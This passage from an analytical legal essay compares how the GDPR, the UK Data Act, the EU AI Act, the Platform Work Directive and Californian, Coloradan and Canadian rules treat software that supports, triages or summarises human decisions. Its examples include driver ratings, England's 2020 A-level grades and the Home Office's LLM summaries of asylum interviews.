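- The criteria must not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must take account of circumstances that speak for a passenger as well as against.
- Member states must give reviewers clear and objective rules for checking a match, and the units must document their reviews.
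- If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.
- In a legal challenge, the court and, unless state security prevents it, the passenger must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them.

The Court based these conditions on the rights to privacy, data protection and equal treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under the Charter, an authority interferes with these rights as soon as it processes the data, so a passenger does not have to show that a match was a decision or that no human was meaningfully involved. The duties apply to both the software and the reviewer, whereas the inquiry under Article 22 ends if a human is found to have been meaningfully involved.

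The visa streaming tool probably would not have met several of these conditions. Its criteria were secret, supervisors mainly checked officers who disagreed with its ratings, and nationality may have been enough for a red rating. But the passenger rulings interpret a particular directive and a particular agreement, both concerning serious crime, and it is uncertain how far courts would apply them to visas or benefits. The rulings also leave part of the feedback problem unsolved. They bar software from rewriting its own criteria, but an official who updates the criteria each year from records of past checks can reproduce the same imbalance.

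## Summarising systems that turn many human judgements into one result

In a summarising system, all the human judgement can come before the software produces a result. A rider who gives a taxi driver one star, for example, may never learn what became of the rating. Dozens of people may take part in this way without anyone who has the power to reject the result looking at it. A border official who checks a match on an air passenger, by contrast, acts after the software and so can reject the match.

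### From many opinions to one number

The process starts when people rate, rank or report somebody. Riders give drivers stars, teachers rank pupils, and customers of an online marketplace report sellers for fraud. Software then applies rules about which judgements to count and how much weight to give them. It may give recent ratings more weight than old ones, discard the highest and lowest marks so that one hostile examiner cannot make a candidate fail, or correct for examiners who usually mark harshly. It then calculates the result from the remaining judgements.

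Finally, a person or a rule acts on the result. A committee might discuss the three candidates with the highest totals. A marketplace might automatically suspend any seller whom five customers report within a month, so five friends of a rival could get a seller suspended.

Averaging several people's judgements reduces error when their mistakes are independent. If each interviewer's mark typically misses a candidate's true merit by one point, the average of four marks typically misses by half a point, because the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of judges. But averaging does not remove mistakes that the judges share. If all the interviewers take off a point for a foreign accent, the average will be a point too low however many interviewers there are.

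Suppose a ride-hailing platform removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6. One driver has 100 ratings, all either five stars or one star. Each one-star rating lowers the average by 0.04, so with ten of them the average is exactly 4.60 and the driver keeps working. With eleven, the average is 4.56 and the platform removes the driver.

None of the raters decided that. The eleven dissatisfied riders travelled on different days, had different complaints and probably knew neither the cut-off nor the driver's average. The other 89 gave the best mark available. Whether the driver stays also depends on how the platform combines the ratings:

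| Rule for combining the 100 ratings | Result with eleven ones | Ones needed to fall below 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.56 | 11 |
| Latest 20 count double, and all the ones are among the older 80 | 4.63 | 13 |
| Latest 20 count double, and all the ones are among them | 4.27 | 7 |
| Average after dropping the five highest and five lowest | 4.73 | 15 |
| Median (the middle rating) | 5 | 50 |

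Bad luck can also get a driver removed. If each rider has an 8% chance of leaving one star, perhaps because of traffic, and otherwise leaves five, the driver's long-run average is 4.68, which is above the cut-off. But any batch of 100 ratings has about an 18% chance of including eleven or more one-star ratings, which is enough to put the driver below it. A platform that checked one batch for each of 1,000 equally good drivers would remove about 176 of them. Prejudice can have the same effect. If three riders in 100 give a driver one star because of her accent, a driver who would have had eight one-star ratings has eleven, and nobody could detect the prejudice from any single rating.

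### Do human opinions add up to a human decision?

A lawyer for the platform could argue that they do. The worry behind Article 22 is that machines will evaluate people, and here people evaluated the driver while the software only calculated an average. Similarly, few people would say that a computer decided a pupil's exam grade when several examiners marked the answers and software added up the marks and compared the total with a grade boundary that a committee had chosen.

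The driver's lawyer would answer that the riders were asked what they thought of a journey, not whether the driver should lose her income. They had no authority over her account and no information about the other ratings. In its draft guidance, the ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily go wrong about whether a human was involved at the right point. Riders did decide that particular rides were bad, but if the decision at issue is whether the driver may keep working, they were involved at the wrong point.

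Combining judgements can even produce a result that most of the judges would reject. Suppose three interviewers each answer two questions about a candidate, and each would hire only someone who is both competent and reliable:

| | Competent? | Reliable? | Would hire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague | Yes | No | No |
| Personnel officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

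Suppose three interviewers would each hire a candidate only if she is both competent and reliable. One thinks she is both, one thinks she is only competent, and one thinks she is only reliable. Software that takes the majority view on each question would hire her, even though two of the three interviewers would have turned her down. Theorists of collective choice call this the discursive dilemma. It is hard to call the hiring the panel's decision unless the panel sees the result and accepts it.

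The driver's lawyer has the better argument about star ratings, but it does not apply to every system that counts opinions. Jurors vote on the question that the verdict settles, and they know how the court will count their votes. Examiners mark the work that the grade certifies, even if they do not know where the grade boundaries will fall. A summarising system looks more like a human decision when the people judging answer the question that the outcome settles and know how their answers will affect it, rather than answering a narrower question and leaving a formula to determine the rest.

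### England's A-level grades in 2020

A dispute of this kind arose in England when the pandemic stopped the 2020 summer exams, including A-levels, the school-leaving qualifications that most universities there use to select students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for two judgements about every pupil in every subject: the grade teachers thought the pupil would have achieved, and the pupil's rank among everyone taking the subject at the school. The teachers' grades were well above those of earlier years, and Ofqual used a statistical model to bring them into line.

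For each subject at each school, the model started from the school's results over the previous three years. It adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors. This gave an expected share of each grade, and the model then handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In a simplified class of 20, it might have worked like this:

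| Grade | Teachers proposed | Model allowed | Ranks that received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3–8 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 9–17 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 18–20 |

Ten of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. The pupil in third place gets a B instead of an A, and nothing in her own work explains why. Her teachers could have proposed an A for the whole class without changing any result, but if they had ranked her second, she would have got the A and a classmate the B. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the ranking was a real query, unlike the proposed grade.

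Where a school had only a few pupils in a subject, its past results were not enough to base a prediction on, so Ofqual relied wholly or partly on the grades teachers had proposed. These were usually higher than the predicted ones, so schools with small classes, many of them private, tended to benefit.

Pupils received their results on 13 August 2020. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade. That week, the UK data protection regulator relayed Ofqual's position that applying the model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in decisions about the grades.

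That position was partly right. The teachers did rank the pupils, and they knew they were helping to grade them, whereas riders who rate a driver do not know that they are helping to decide about her job. But the model determined how many pupils could have each grade. Exam board staff supervised the calculation without assessing individual pupils' work, and the teachers, who knew that work, could not raise a grade after seeing the model's result. A pupil's complaint about her rank would therefore concern a human decision, but a complaint about the number of As would not. Article 22 refers to a single decision, so it is hard to apply when the work is divided in this way. The Norwegian regulator's objection to the International Baccalaureate's grades avoided this difficulty, because grades that depend on a school's record can be unfair to a pupil regardless of who or what awards them.

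On 17 August, after protests by pupils, the authorities withdrew the calculated grades. Pupils received the grade their teachers had proposed, or the calculated one if it was higher. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that people had threatened to sue, but that the system was withdrawn before a court could hear a case. Ofqual's position therefore remains untested in court.

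Williams argues that public authorities can seldom rely on consent to automate a decision, because people dealing with the state are rarely free to refuse. They will generally need legislation that permits the automation and sets out safeguards. If the grading had counted as solely automated, Ofqual would probably have had to identify such a law.

### Drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings

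Regulators have had to decide whether customers' ratings on work platforms count as human involvement. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch fine against Uber rested partly on driver accounts that its systems deactivated when ratings fell below a threshold. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch authority, explains that these deactivations were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

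Human passengers gave all of those ratings. The finding therefore makes sense only if rating a driver does not count as taking part in the decision to remove her. The regulators reached that view without needing a theory of summarising systems. Uber has appealed, so the courts may still disagree.

Uber also disputes the facts, and told Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low customer ratings in 2021.

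That small number also weakens any argument that human decisions would have cost too much. Spending an hour on each of the 126 drivers would have taken 18 seven-hour working days a year for all of Europe. In an hour, a reviewer could read the riders' comments, check whether the bad ratings all came from one night of roadworks, and call the driver.

An average is harder to contest than an accusation. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A driver accused of fraud can clear herself by showing that the trip took place, but a driver with an average rating of 4.56 has no specific allegation to disprove, because the riders were entitled to their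 opinions.

She could still challenge individual ratings, but a successful challenge may not be enough. Suppose she proves that one of her eleven one-star ratings was meant for another driver, and the platform deletes it. She now has ten one-star ratings out of 99 and an average of about 4.596, which is still below the cut-off. To reach it, she would need a second deletion or a new five-star rating to replace the deleted one. A reviewer who can correct ratings but must then apply the cut-off has less authority than the word "review" suggests.

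Fear of a low average rating also changes how people work. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told researchers they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could hurt their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A high average may therefore partly reflect a driver's willingness to take risks that the platform would not openly ask drivers to take.

### The Platform Work Directive and its missed deadline

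The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with such cases more directly than Article 22. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists rights to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Many of these protections extend to people who are genuinely self-employed. For others, the Directive presumes employment where the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise.

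Under Article 22, a platform that suspends a driver for falling below the cut-off could argue that the riders' ratings made the process partly human, or that automation was necessary for the contract. Neither argument helps under the Directive, which requires a human to take the decision to suspend her. A manager could still rubber-stamp these decisions by removing everyone on a list of drivers rated below 4.6. The manager would formally have taken each decision, and national courts will have to decide whether that is enough. They can draw on the rulings on meaningful involvement.

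The Directive's rule that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems may matter more for ratings than its requirement for a human at the end of the process. In the example of the 100 ratings, counting recent rides double instead of using a plain average lowered the limit from eleven bad ratings to as few as seven. Representatives who learn of such a change in advance can object on behalf of all drivers, which is more efficient than hundreds of individual reviews afterwards.

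The Directive applies to drivers only through national law, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France's labour minister had already said that the country would be late.

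A fourth state met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. It appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Among the other states, the Czech Republic has published a draft law whose main provisions were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, Szabová (2026) reported in August in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. *A window of opportunity at risk* finds that the debate in Germany has increasingly narrowed to workers' legal classification, although the Directive also regulates algorithms.

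The Commission has urged governments to act swiftly, and the Court of Justice can fine those that do not. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late. But a fine goes to the EU, not to the driver. Directives bind states, so a driver in a country without a national law generally cannot enforce this one against a private company. For now, most drivers in the EU depend on the GDPR, so their case depends on whether their removal was solely automated.

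### Machine-written summaries of asylum interviews

"Summarising" has a more everyday meaning that is easy to confuse with Binns and Veale's. A large language model, software that generates text after training on a great deal of it, can condense a long case file into a page for the official who will decide the case. The source is usually a record of facts or of one person's account, not a set of verdicts by several judges, and the official acts after the software. This makes the tool a supporting system. (A platform that had a model condense 100 riders' comments for a manager would be doing both things at once.)

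The UK Home Office has tested an Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which turns interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more into a short document for the decision-maker. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

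Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The work therefore took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, so officials were probably still reading much of the transcript. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

The summaries were less reliable. Technical specialists read each one before any official used it, and withdrew 9% because they were inaccurate or left information out. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. That is about six officials, since only 26 people answered the survey that the evaluation relies on. Some users also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

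The quality check compared decisions made without summaries with decisions made after specialists had removed the worst summaries, so it is limited evidence of how the tool would perform without that screening. If the tool were used on 10,000 cases and 9% of its summaries were again defective, 900 files would contain a defective summary unless someone caught it. The Home Office called the pilots small, and recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full roll-out and evaluating it again afterwards.

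The roll-out came in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tool's suspension. It reports that caseworkers do not have to check summaries against the transcript, and that applicants are not told about the tool and cannot see or correct what it writes about them. The briefing dates from June but still relies on the pilot's error figures, so it offers no evidence of how the tool performs in ordinary use. It identifies the model as GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model might well leave out less, but that would need testing on asylum interviews, where many applicants speak through an interpreter. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a further risk of misinterpretation.

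When asked in April how the department would keep defective summaries from caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris replied that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is an aid to casework (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). This fairly describes the caseworker as the one who decides, but it does not establish how much of what the caseworker knows about the claim comes from the software.

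### How an omission steers a decision

A bank clerk who sees a score of 540 can read the file and disagree with the score, but an official in a hurry may read a summary instead of the file. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and described by the immigration law site EIN, the Home Office's tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not merely index existing text.

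Suppose a man says on page 12 of his interview transcript that militants threatened his village, and on page 41 that they came to his house and asked for him by name. The summary includes the threat but omits the visit. The official finds no sign that anyone was looking for him in particular, concludes that he faced the same danger as everyone else in the region, and refuses the claim. Every sentence in the summary is true and the refusal is consistent with it, so a supervisor who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

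A summary can also leave out uncertainty that a person expressed. If the man said that his arrest was "in 2018, I think, or early 2019", and the summary gives 2018, a police document from January 2019 will seem to contradict him. Officials often judge asylum seekers by whether their accounts are consistent, so they could disbelieve him because of a contradiction that the software created.

Interviews with the officials are unlikely to reveal such effects. None of the 11 whom the Home Office interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, especially if they also read the transcripts. But an official who never saw page 41 cannot tell whether it would have changed the decision. In the experiments on recruiters and judges, researchers could compare a person's choice with the advice on the screen. A summary contains no recommendation to compare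 with, so researchers would have to give similar officials the same case with and without the missing passage.

Article 22 is a poor fit for the same reason. The ICO considers that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to affect anyone significantly. An asylum interview is far more serious than most meetings, but the summary still proposes no outcome. A refused applicant could try to argue that the summary played a determining role, as the credit score did in SCHUFA, but would first have to discover that it existed and then show what the official did not read.

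Practical remedies are easier to find than legal ones. If the summary included references to the transcript, officials could verify each statement in seconds, but the references would not reveal what the summary had left out. Reading the transcript first and using the summary afterwards as a reminder would protect against omissions, but would use up some of the 23 minutes saved. The easiest check may be to show the summary to the applicant or a lawyer before the decision, since the applicant gave the interview and is most likely to notice that the summary leaves out page 41.

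## What different laws ask of systems that only contribute to a decision

A law that covers only decisions made by software alone will usually not apply when an official reads a machine-written summary and then decides an asylum claim. Other laws have a lower threshold. In Colorado, from January 2027, the software's output will need only to have had more than a trivial effect on the outcome. In Canada's federal government, the software need only have assisted. An employer using the same hiring tool in two places can therefore have many special duties in one and none in the other.

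### The UK's four new articles

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In the EU, that test still rests on regulators' guidelines rather than statute.

The Act also introduced a requirement that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". This makes reliance on a supporting system's score part of the British test. The ICO explains in its draft that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. But heavy profiling is only one factor, and the Act sets no threshold for it. The EU's Court of Justice instead addressed reliance in SCHUFA by treating the score itself as a decision. British courts may take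 that ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

Article 22B keeps the old prohibition mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions. The prohibition also covers decisions for which an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. For other decisions, an organisation with a lawful basis may automate if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox (2026) calls this "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* and notes that the change is not retroactive.

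Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use them to settle whether a recruiter who has six minutes per application is meaningfully involved. That would be quicker than waiting for a court to decide, but it would also let a government exempt a process it finds convenient.

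The same Act contains two other tests. For the police, a decision is significant only if it has an adverse effect, legal or otherwise. This excludes favourable decisions, whose status the European texts leave in doubt. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside this definition if someone had that opportunity, even if they didn't use it. The bank clerk with 80 files a day and time for one override has the opportunity in every file, so none of the 80 decisions would be entirely automated under this test.

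A statutory code will follow the ICO's draft guidance on the ordinary test and will carry more legal force. Courts will have to take the code into account, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. In October the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code, including on AI agents that act on people's behalf, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

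### "Solely" stays in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations already allowed: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban. The words "only where" would still forbid such decisions in all other situations, so the looser contract exception is the larger change.

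The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has kept more of the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), which analysed a leaked draft, found that the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" appeared to be gone.

The amendments, which the EU has not yet adopted, concern when an organisation may leave a decision to software. They would not change what counts as automated, so a supporting system would still fall within or outside Article 22 for the same reasons as today.

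### Preparatory tasks and oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches duties to a system because of what its provider intends it for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is available if the provider intends the system to do one of the following:

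- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the last sentence of Article 6(3), a listed system is "always" high-risk if it profiles people. This limits the exemption for preparatory tasks, which suppliers could otherwise claim for almost any supporting system. The hiring software can't use the exemption because its score from 0 to 100 evaluates an applicant using personal data, which is profiling. A tool that translates CVs or finds duplicate applications can still qualify.

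Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

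An employer can meet these duties and still make solely automated decisions. Suppose a trained supervisor watches the triaging software on a dashboard while it rejects 800 applicants. She could reverse any rejection or stop the software, but she opens no files, so no human takes part in any of the 800 decisions. Article 14 concerns whether people can intervene, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether somebody actually considered the particular case. LOTI makes a similar distinction in British law, where human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in its own right.

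Article 14 does require a check of every case for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. There is no such rule for hiring. The Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so complying with one is no defence under the other. Records of an overseer's training and authority would still be useful evidence in a dispute about Article 22 of the GDPR, because the regulators' criteria include both.

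Article 86 is more useful to a rejected applicant. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems in Annex III, even if the software did not decide alone. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A candidate could use the article if a recruiter rejected her after reading both her letter and her score, although the employer might argue that the decision was based on the letter. The article does not give her a right to have the decision reviewed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to the explanation.

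These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May that changes the timetable, and that the Council promised to approve it if Parliament adopted the same text. Under the compromise, the rules for Annex III uses, including the classification in Article 6 and the oversight duty in Article 14, start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date, but the right it gives depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use before the classification rule applies.

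### California: has software replaced the human?

California's rules apply to technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker). Software substantially replaces a human when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with whatever else is relevant, and have the power to reach a different decision based on that analysis.

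California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, first proposed rules covering technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which would have included many supporting systems. Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to avoid stifling the AI industry, and the final version dropped these words, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The regulator also removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules. When a commenter worried that this created a loophole, the regulator replied that it did not, because the definition covers "any technology" that performs the regulated function.

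Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 if they are above a certain size, for example with annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households. They must give notice before using the system, explain the outcome on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan points out that an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if a hiring tool only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. Some of the 800 applicants whom software rejected may therefore have a right to an explanation but no right to appeal to a human.

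### Colorado: did the output affect the outcome?

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law regulating "high-risk" AI systems before it took effect. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the old law had come under pressure from President Trump's administration and from a developer's lawsuit, which the US Department of Justice supported.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influence[s]" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one). It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

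The British and Californian rules don't cover a decision that a recruiter has reviewed carefully, but Colorado's law still does if the score influenced the result. Colorado instead provides human review as a remedy. After an adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The candidate can then request a review by someone who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". That requirement directly addresses automation bias, although the employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the employer 60 days to correct the problem.

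The law exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, translate or route information for human review of administrative processing. It also exempts customer service triage and administrative routing, provided they do not materially influence who gets a job or a service. Calling a tool "routing" is therefore not enough to exempt it, which is better than relying on the supplier's description.

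How much influence counts as material is still disputed. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules in August with two possible standards. Under both, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the department would presume material influence in many ordinary cases. The presumption would have three conditions. The output must constrain the options, set a threshold or rate the individual. The decision-maker must have seen the output, or the employer must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The outcome must be consistent with the output. An employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent judgement. Byte Back (2026) says this includes evidence that the decision-maker had authority to reach a different result.

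The department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw complained that the presumption still went beyond the statute. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, to adopt rules on explanations and reviews. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the date.

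### Canada: did software assist at all?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a Treasury Board policy, not a statute, and it binds federal departments but not private employers. It took effect in 2019 and applies to technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". That wording covers both software that gives an official a score to consider alongside a file and software that refuses an application by itself.

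How strict the duties are depends on the likely effects. Before a department uses a system, it completes a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Requirements for notice, explanation and outside review also increase with the level.

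A wide definition is easier to accept when the duties for minor systems are light. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own project, and its staff have less work to do if the project is given a lower level.

### The hiring process under each law

The table shows how the laws apply to the three versions of the firm with 1,000 applicants. In the first, a recruiter reads every application beside its score. In the second, software rejects 800 applicants unread. In the third, a formula combines three interviewers' marks. The table assumes that the firm is large enough for California's rules and the American and AI Act provisions already apply.

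| Law and main words of the test | Supporting | Triaging | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: "based solely on automated processing" | No, if the reading is meaningful. **Uncertain** if the score largely settles the outcome | Yes, for the 800 | **Uncertain** |
| UK, Article 22A: "no meaningful human involvement" | No, if the reading is meaningful. **Uncertain** if profiling dominates | Yes, for the 800 | **Uncertain** |
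| EU AI Act, Article 6: listed use, "always" high-risk with profiling | Yes | Yes, for all 1,000 | Probably not, if people fixed the formula |
| California: "substantially replace" | No, if the recruiter meets all three conditions | Yes, for the 800 | Probably yes |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Probably yes | Yes | **Uncertain** |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" (federal departments only) | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |

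Triage that ends in a rejection no person has reviewed is the easy case, so the 800 rejections get the same treatment under each law. The laws differ on most of the other cases.

Summarising systems are hard to classify. Under the British draft guidance, people who only supply data are not meaningfully involved in a decision, but software that only applies a rule made by humans makes no decision of its own. A court could treat the pass mark of 6.5 as such a rule, or it could treat the weighted total as an evaluation of the candidate that nobody reviewed.

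California's narrow test works better here than one might expect. Its three conditions require somebody to analyse the output, which the interviewers cannot do because they finish before there is any output. The state exempts calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, so using a simple formula does not by itself avoid the test.

Colorado exempts calculators without imposing that condition. It also exempts spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning. A spreadsheet that automatically passes everyone who scores at least 6.5 arguably requires no human analysis. Candidate B, who failed with 6.3, might therefore have rights if the firm bought interview software, but not if a personnel officer did the same three multiplications on a calculator. A fixed formula is probably not AI under the AI Act, because people defined every rule in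 it. The Act would probably apply if the firm used machine learning to set the weights from past hires.

### Steps before the last one

Binns and Veale's fifth complication was that attention to the final step can distract from the steps before it. The final step in a chained process is also where human involvement is easiest to find. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants are excellent, and the software puts 20 of them below its cut-off. Even a perfect recruiter and three perfect interviewers cannot recover those 20. An inspector who starts from the ten job offers and asks who chose these people will find plenty of human judgement, but no sign that the software excluded 20 excellent applicants.

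Some laws now deal with such steps directly. The ICO's draft describes a hospital that uses software to predict how urgently incoming patients need care. If the hospital triages patients on that prediction without meaningful human involvement, the ICO treats the triage as automated decision-making, even though doctors and nurses will presumably treat every patient later. On that reasoning, the sorting is itself a decision, and care that comes too late cannot undo its effect. In Colorado's law, the word "constraining" covers software that narrows the options before a human chooses.

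A step can still fall outside the law because its effect is too small. When the bank hides its 6% rate from the clerk, the borrower pays 9%, or €300 more in interest. In California, she would probably have no claim, because the rules cover the provision or denial of a loan and she got one. Colorado's law also covers worse prices, but only if they are likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, and an extra €300 on a €10,000 loan may not do that.

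Design choices are harder to contest. Somebody at the hiring firm or its supplier decided that a gap in employment should lower the score. That choice affected every applicant with a gap, but it was not a decision about any one of them, and it may have been made years before they applied. A rejected applicant can contest her own rejection, but even if a reviewer corrects her score, she has no way to contest the rule about gaps.

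There is still a reason to start from the last step, which is usually where the person learns that something has gone wrong and where somebody can still change it. In the chained process, the firm scores 1,000 people, puts scores beside 200 files and runs the formula on 40 sets of marks. If each automated step counted as a separate decision, the firm would owe 1,240 notices, many of them to people whom the step had helped. Giving one explanation for each of the 990 rejections, covering every step up to that point, would take fewer documents and be more useful.

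### Other ways to trigger the duties

Tests of human involvement depend on what reviewers do, and the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A test based on the system's influence on the decision avoids some of this difficulty, because a score can influence even a diligent recruiter.

Its weakness is that causation is hard to prove. In its earlier comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce correctly argued that agreement between an output and a decision does not show that one caused the other. Suppose the software gives 800 of the 1,000 applicants a low score, and a recruiter glances at the scores but ignores them. She invites 40 people and rejects 960. If her choices have nothing to do with the scores, she will reject about 768 of the low scorers. The draft presumption would apply to all 768, even though the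 software influenced none of her decisions.

But the employer could rebut the presumption with its own records, while the rejected applicants have no comparable evidence. Writing a one-minute note on each of the 768 files would add about 13 hours to the 100 hours of reading. Putting the burden on the employer is reasonable when the main consequence is that it must explain itself, but would be less reasonable if the consequence were a large fine.

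Impact assessments can examine design choices before anyone is harmed, and they cover the whole chain without anyone having to identify which step was the decision. But they give the rejected applicant nothing, and they can go out of date, as some of the Home Office's equality assessments for visa routing did. Colorado's new law no longer requires them.

People can use rights tied to effects, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86, without knowing how the decision was made, because they know when they have been refused a job or a loan. Explanations take little enough work to offer whenever software influenced a significant refusal. A fresh human review takes much more work, and it makes most sense to guarantee it to people whose case no human has considered. Using a single test for both makes explanations too rare or reviews too burdensome.

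Business groups object that broad tests burden organisations that use trivial tools. The technology association CCIA (2026) calls Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and fears that it will disrupt routine operations. Colorado's law also sets no minimum size for organisations, so a charity with five employees that buys a CV-scoring tool would owe the same notices as a bank. Crenshaw adds that the state has published no quantitative estimate of the costs.

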